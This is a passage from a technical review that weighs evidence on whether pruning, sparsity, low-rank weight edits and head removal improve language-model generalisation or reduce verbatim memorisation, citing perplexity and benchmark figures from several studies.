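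Pruning can harm smaller models more. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports a WikiText perplexity of 27.60 for the dense OPT-125M, which has 125 million weights. At 50% sparsity, six pruning methods raised perplexity to between 30.79 and 200.3. At 90%, the best result was 79.84.

Individual benchmarks can improve while a model gets worse overall. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) used magnitude pruning to remove half the weights of Llama 2 13B. Perplexity rose from 4.57 to 6.37, and average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 57.0% to 51.1%. But the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 36.9% to 39.5%. When magnitude pruning removed exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, the TruthfulQA score was 38.4%, still above the dense model's, while accuracy on the exam questions in MMLU fell from 55.4% to 29.7%, where guessing among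 the four options would give 25%.

Guessing also complicates comparisons between heavily pruned models. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) points out that a score of 25% or 33% may be no better than chance. At 90% and 99% sparsity, the method with the best benchmark scores had infinite perplexity.

There is at least one apparent exception. *D²Prune* (2026) reports that LLaMA-2-70B had higher average task accuracy with half its weights removed than the dense model had, and takes this as evidence of strong generalisation. But this is one model's average over seven tasks, and TruthfulQA shows that a benchmark score can rise for reasons other than better generalisation. Lower loss on new text would be stronger evidence.

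Most of these methods use little or no retraining, which can make pruning look worse than it is. In *Small LLMs* (2026), one model had a WikiText-2 perplexity of about 36,800 immediately after pruning. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, it performed about as well as models pruned to the same sparsity by other methods. A retrained model might beat its dense original, but a fair test would also train the dense model on the same additional text.

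### Pruning during pretraining

*The Journey Matters* compared models pruned during pretraining with dense models trained on the same number of tokens. It matched each pair by average number of weights over training, so both models needed about the same amount of computation in theory. The largest pruned model began with 1.14 billion weights and ended at 50% sparsity after training on 144 billion tokens. Its final loss was 2.44, compared with 2.46 for the matching dense model (the paper labels these figures perplexities, but they are in the range of its losses). Across five benchmarks, the pruned model had an average accuracy of 42.42% and the dense model 42.45%.

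The pruned model was therefore about as good as a dense model that ended training with 1.34 times as many weights. This is useful for anyone who wants a smaller model, but it does not show that removing weights improved generalisation. The paper's formula for the final loss is

$$
L=\frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,
$$

where *N̄* is the average number of weights during training, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are positive constants fitted to the results. Pruning lowers *N̄*, so the formula predicts a higher loss than the full-size dense original would reach on the same text. With the schedule that ended at 80% sparsity, *N̄* was about 40% of the starting number.

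The formula was less accurate for pruned models, with an average error of 0.03 at 60% sparsity compared with 0.007 for dense models. *The Journey Matters* attributes the difference to a regularising effect of sparsity that the formula leaves out. But these are absolute errors, so they do not show whether the pruned models did better or worse than predicted. The dataset contained 197.7 billion tokens, more than any run used, so there was probably little overfitting for regularisation to reduce.

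*Sparse-BitNet* (2026) compares dense models with sparse models of the same original size, which have a fixed number of zeros in every group of eight weights. It trained models of three sizes on about 50 billion tokens. Sparsity raised perplexity from 21.91 to 23.11 in the smallest model, from 18.10 to 18.70 in the next, and from 16.03 to 16.48 in the largest. Perplexity rose less in models whose weights could take only three values.

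### Training repeatedly on limited text

Overfitting returns when developers repeat a small collection of text many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. As they increased the number of passes, the training loss of a model with 300 million weights kept falling, but its validation loss eventually rose. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights had a higher validation loss than one with 600 million, even though the researchers had tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each size.

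That result seems to support the size-reduction hypothesis, but stronger weight decay reversed it. The best setting was 0.8 for the smallest model, with 150 million weights, and 3.2 for the two largest. Validation loss then fell steadily with size, following

$$
\text{loss}\approx 3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},
$$

where *N* is the number of weights in billions. The formula gives about 3.51 for 600 million weights and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. The larger model had done worse because it was poorly regularised, and removing weights was not necessary to fix it. The original comparison was also imperfect, since the larger model had only 16 layers and the smaller one had 24.

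Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found that validation loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes through 10 to 100 million tokens, and that larger models reached their minimum sooner. Averaging the outputs of separately trained models reduced the later rise in loss. With the same computation, four models together had a loss 0.16 lower than one model twice as wide.

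Their theory links the rise to variance. It describes simplified models that each learn from their own fixed random features. If *E* such models train on the same data and their predictions are averaged, the expected squared error is

$$
C_{\text{cross}}+\frac{C_{\text{self}}-C_{\text{cross}}}{E}.
$$

Here *C*_self is one model's expected squared error and *C*_cross is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. The difference between them is the variance due to each model's random features. When the labels contain no noise and the models have exactly as many weights as training examples, only this variance keeps growing late in training. The classical argument for pruning is about a different variance, the one between models trained on different samples. Averaging more models also uses more weights in total, which itself reduces the error.

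Language models can overfit severely on very small datasets. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained a model with 336 million weights on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Validation loss was lowest after about five passes through the data, at 4.89 (a perplexity of about 133), but rose to 7.61 (about 2,000) after 32. Replacing some tokens at random during training reduced the final loss to 6.87, though each result comes from a single run.

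The harm can extend to accuracy. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), a model's accuracy rose for about 50 passes of continued training on a limited collection of mathematical text, then fell sharply.

Sparsity might help under these conditions. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) trained sparse models for up to 16 passes over as many as 2.6 billion different tokens. For a fixed amount of text, loss was lowest at about 50% sparsity, and sparse models benefited from repetition for longer. This is the most favourable evidence for sparsity in language models, but the models were sparse during training rather than pruned afterwards. The paper's formula treats sparsity and the number of active weights as separate variables. At a fixed number of active weights, 50% sparsity means starting from a network twice as large, so the benefit may not come from having fewer weights. A stricter test would compare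 the sparse models with dense ones whose weight decay had been tuned as carefully as in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

"Sparse" can also describe a model that keeps all its weights but uses only some of them for each token. A mixture-of-experts model does this by sending each token to a few of its many subnetworks. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models overfit repeated text more than dense models do. The assignment of tokens to subnetworks soon became fixed, so each subnetwork kept training on the same small share of the text. Dropout reduced the problem.

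### Higher accuracy from simpler weight matrices

Some changes to a trained model do raise its accuracy without retraining. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, did this by simplifying individual weight matrices, the tables of weights that connect one layer to the next. Any matrix *W* can be written as a sum of simple components,

$$
W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0,
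$$

where *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are lists of numbers of length one and σᵢ is the strength of component *i*. Sharma and colleagues kept the strongest components of a chosen matrix and discarded the rest, sometimes as many as 99% of them. This is related to pruning, but the simplified matrix usually contains no zeros.

The table shows accuracy before and after this change for two models.

| Task | GPT-J before (%) | GPT-J after (%) | Llama 2 before (%) | Llama 2 after (%) |
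|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 13.1 | 24.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| HotPotQA (open questions) | 19.6 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 50.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 64.5 |
| Gender from a biography | 70.9 | 97.5 | 75.5 | 88.4 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1 | 38.3 | 44.8 | 63.4 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases across eight tasks and three models. For each combination of model and task, Sharma and colleagues used a fifth of the examples to search for the best matrix and number of components, then tested the result on the rest. The gains are therefore real for those tasks, but the search is a form of training on each task, and the unmodified model had no comparable training.

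GPT-J's perplexity on its original training text rose from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, so its general prediction did not improve by this measure. Since this was training text, the rise does not establish that predictions on new text also became worse. On the tasks themselves, loss on held-out examples rose in six of the 22 cases where accuracy improved. On the gender task, GPT-J's loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20 even though its accuracy rose by more than 26 points.

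The improvement on CounterFact seems to come from better recall of what the model learned in training rather than from less overfitting. The questions concern facts that appear in GPT-J's training text, and the largest gains were on facts that appear there rarely. The original model often answered with common words such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak components, the model often gave a wrong answer of the right type. They suggest that the weak components interfere with the strong ones.

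### Pruning and verbatim recall

A language model has memorised a passage if it can continue the opening word for word. Memorisation is overfitting in the strict sense only if it makes predictions on new text worse, and it may hardly affect the gap between training and test loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 on new text and on 99% of its training passages, and a loss near zero on the 1% it has memorised. Its training loss is about 1.98, so the gap is only about 0.02.

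Several researchers have reduced recall by removing parts of trained models. *Pruning as a Defense* (Gupta, Waghela and colleagues, 2025) used magnitude pruning. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) removed directions in weight space. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) removed attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. The table gives one result from each.

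| Study | Model | Recall before | Recall after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Pythia-12B | 2.2% | 1.4% | 7.42 | 8.20 |
| Merullo and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B | 99.9% | 3.4% | 19.04 | 22.84 |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | GPT-2-XL | 5,590 passages | 315 passages | 10.08 | 9.16 |

The recall figures are not comparable across rows because Gupta and colleagues tested a random sample of training passages, while the other two studies began with passages the model was known to recite.

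Gupta and colleagues pruned five Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion weights. Recall fell and perplexity rose in all of them. Pruning only the attention layers of the largest model reduced recall further, to 0.8%, and raised perplexity to 10.79. The researchers conclude that pruning maintains performance, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They do not specify which text they used to measure perplexity, so the results do not show how much pruning worsened predictions on new text.

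Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's result looks more like a reduction in overfitting, because perplexity fell along with recall. They froze GPT-2-XL's weights, learned a switch for each of its 1,200 attention heads on part of WikiText-103, removed 729 heads, and measured perplexity on a different part. Perplexity also fell slightly in two Pythia models, from 7.56 to 7.32 and from 6.90 to 6.73.

However, the procedure kept the set of heads with the best loss relative to the full model on a batch of WikiText passages, so it adapted the pruned model to that kind of text, while the full model received no such adaptation. When the researchers instead chose heads using LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, LAMBADA accuracy rose slightly in two models and fell in the third. They report each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark used to choose its heads,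 so the effect on general accuracy is unknown. Removing the same number of heads from GPT-2-XL at random raised its WikiText perplexity to 146.82, so removing heads was not enough by itself to improve perplexity.

Merullo and colleagues tested a much wider range of abilities. Like Optimal Brain Damage, their method uses the curvature of the loss to decide what to remove. Memorising a passage can create sharp curvature in some direction, but the direction differs from passage to passage. When the curvature is averaged over a large body of text, these directions look flat, while directions shared by many passages stay curved. The researchers removed the flattest directions from three late layers of OLMo-2 7B.

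The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept only 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its recall of facts fell most for those that were rare in training, the opposite of what Sharma and colleagues found on CounterFact.

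The same method did improve an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised, then removed its flattest directions. The share of wrong labels it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, though a model trained on clean labels reached 77.2%. The classifier had memorised mistakes that harmed its predictions on new images, whereas much of what the language model lost was useful, such as rare facts and the ability to add.
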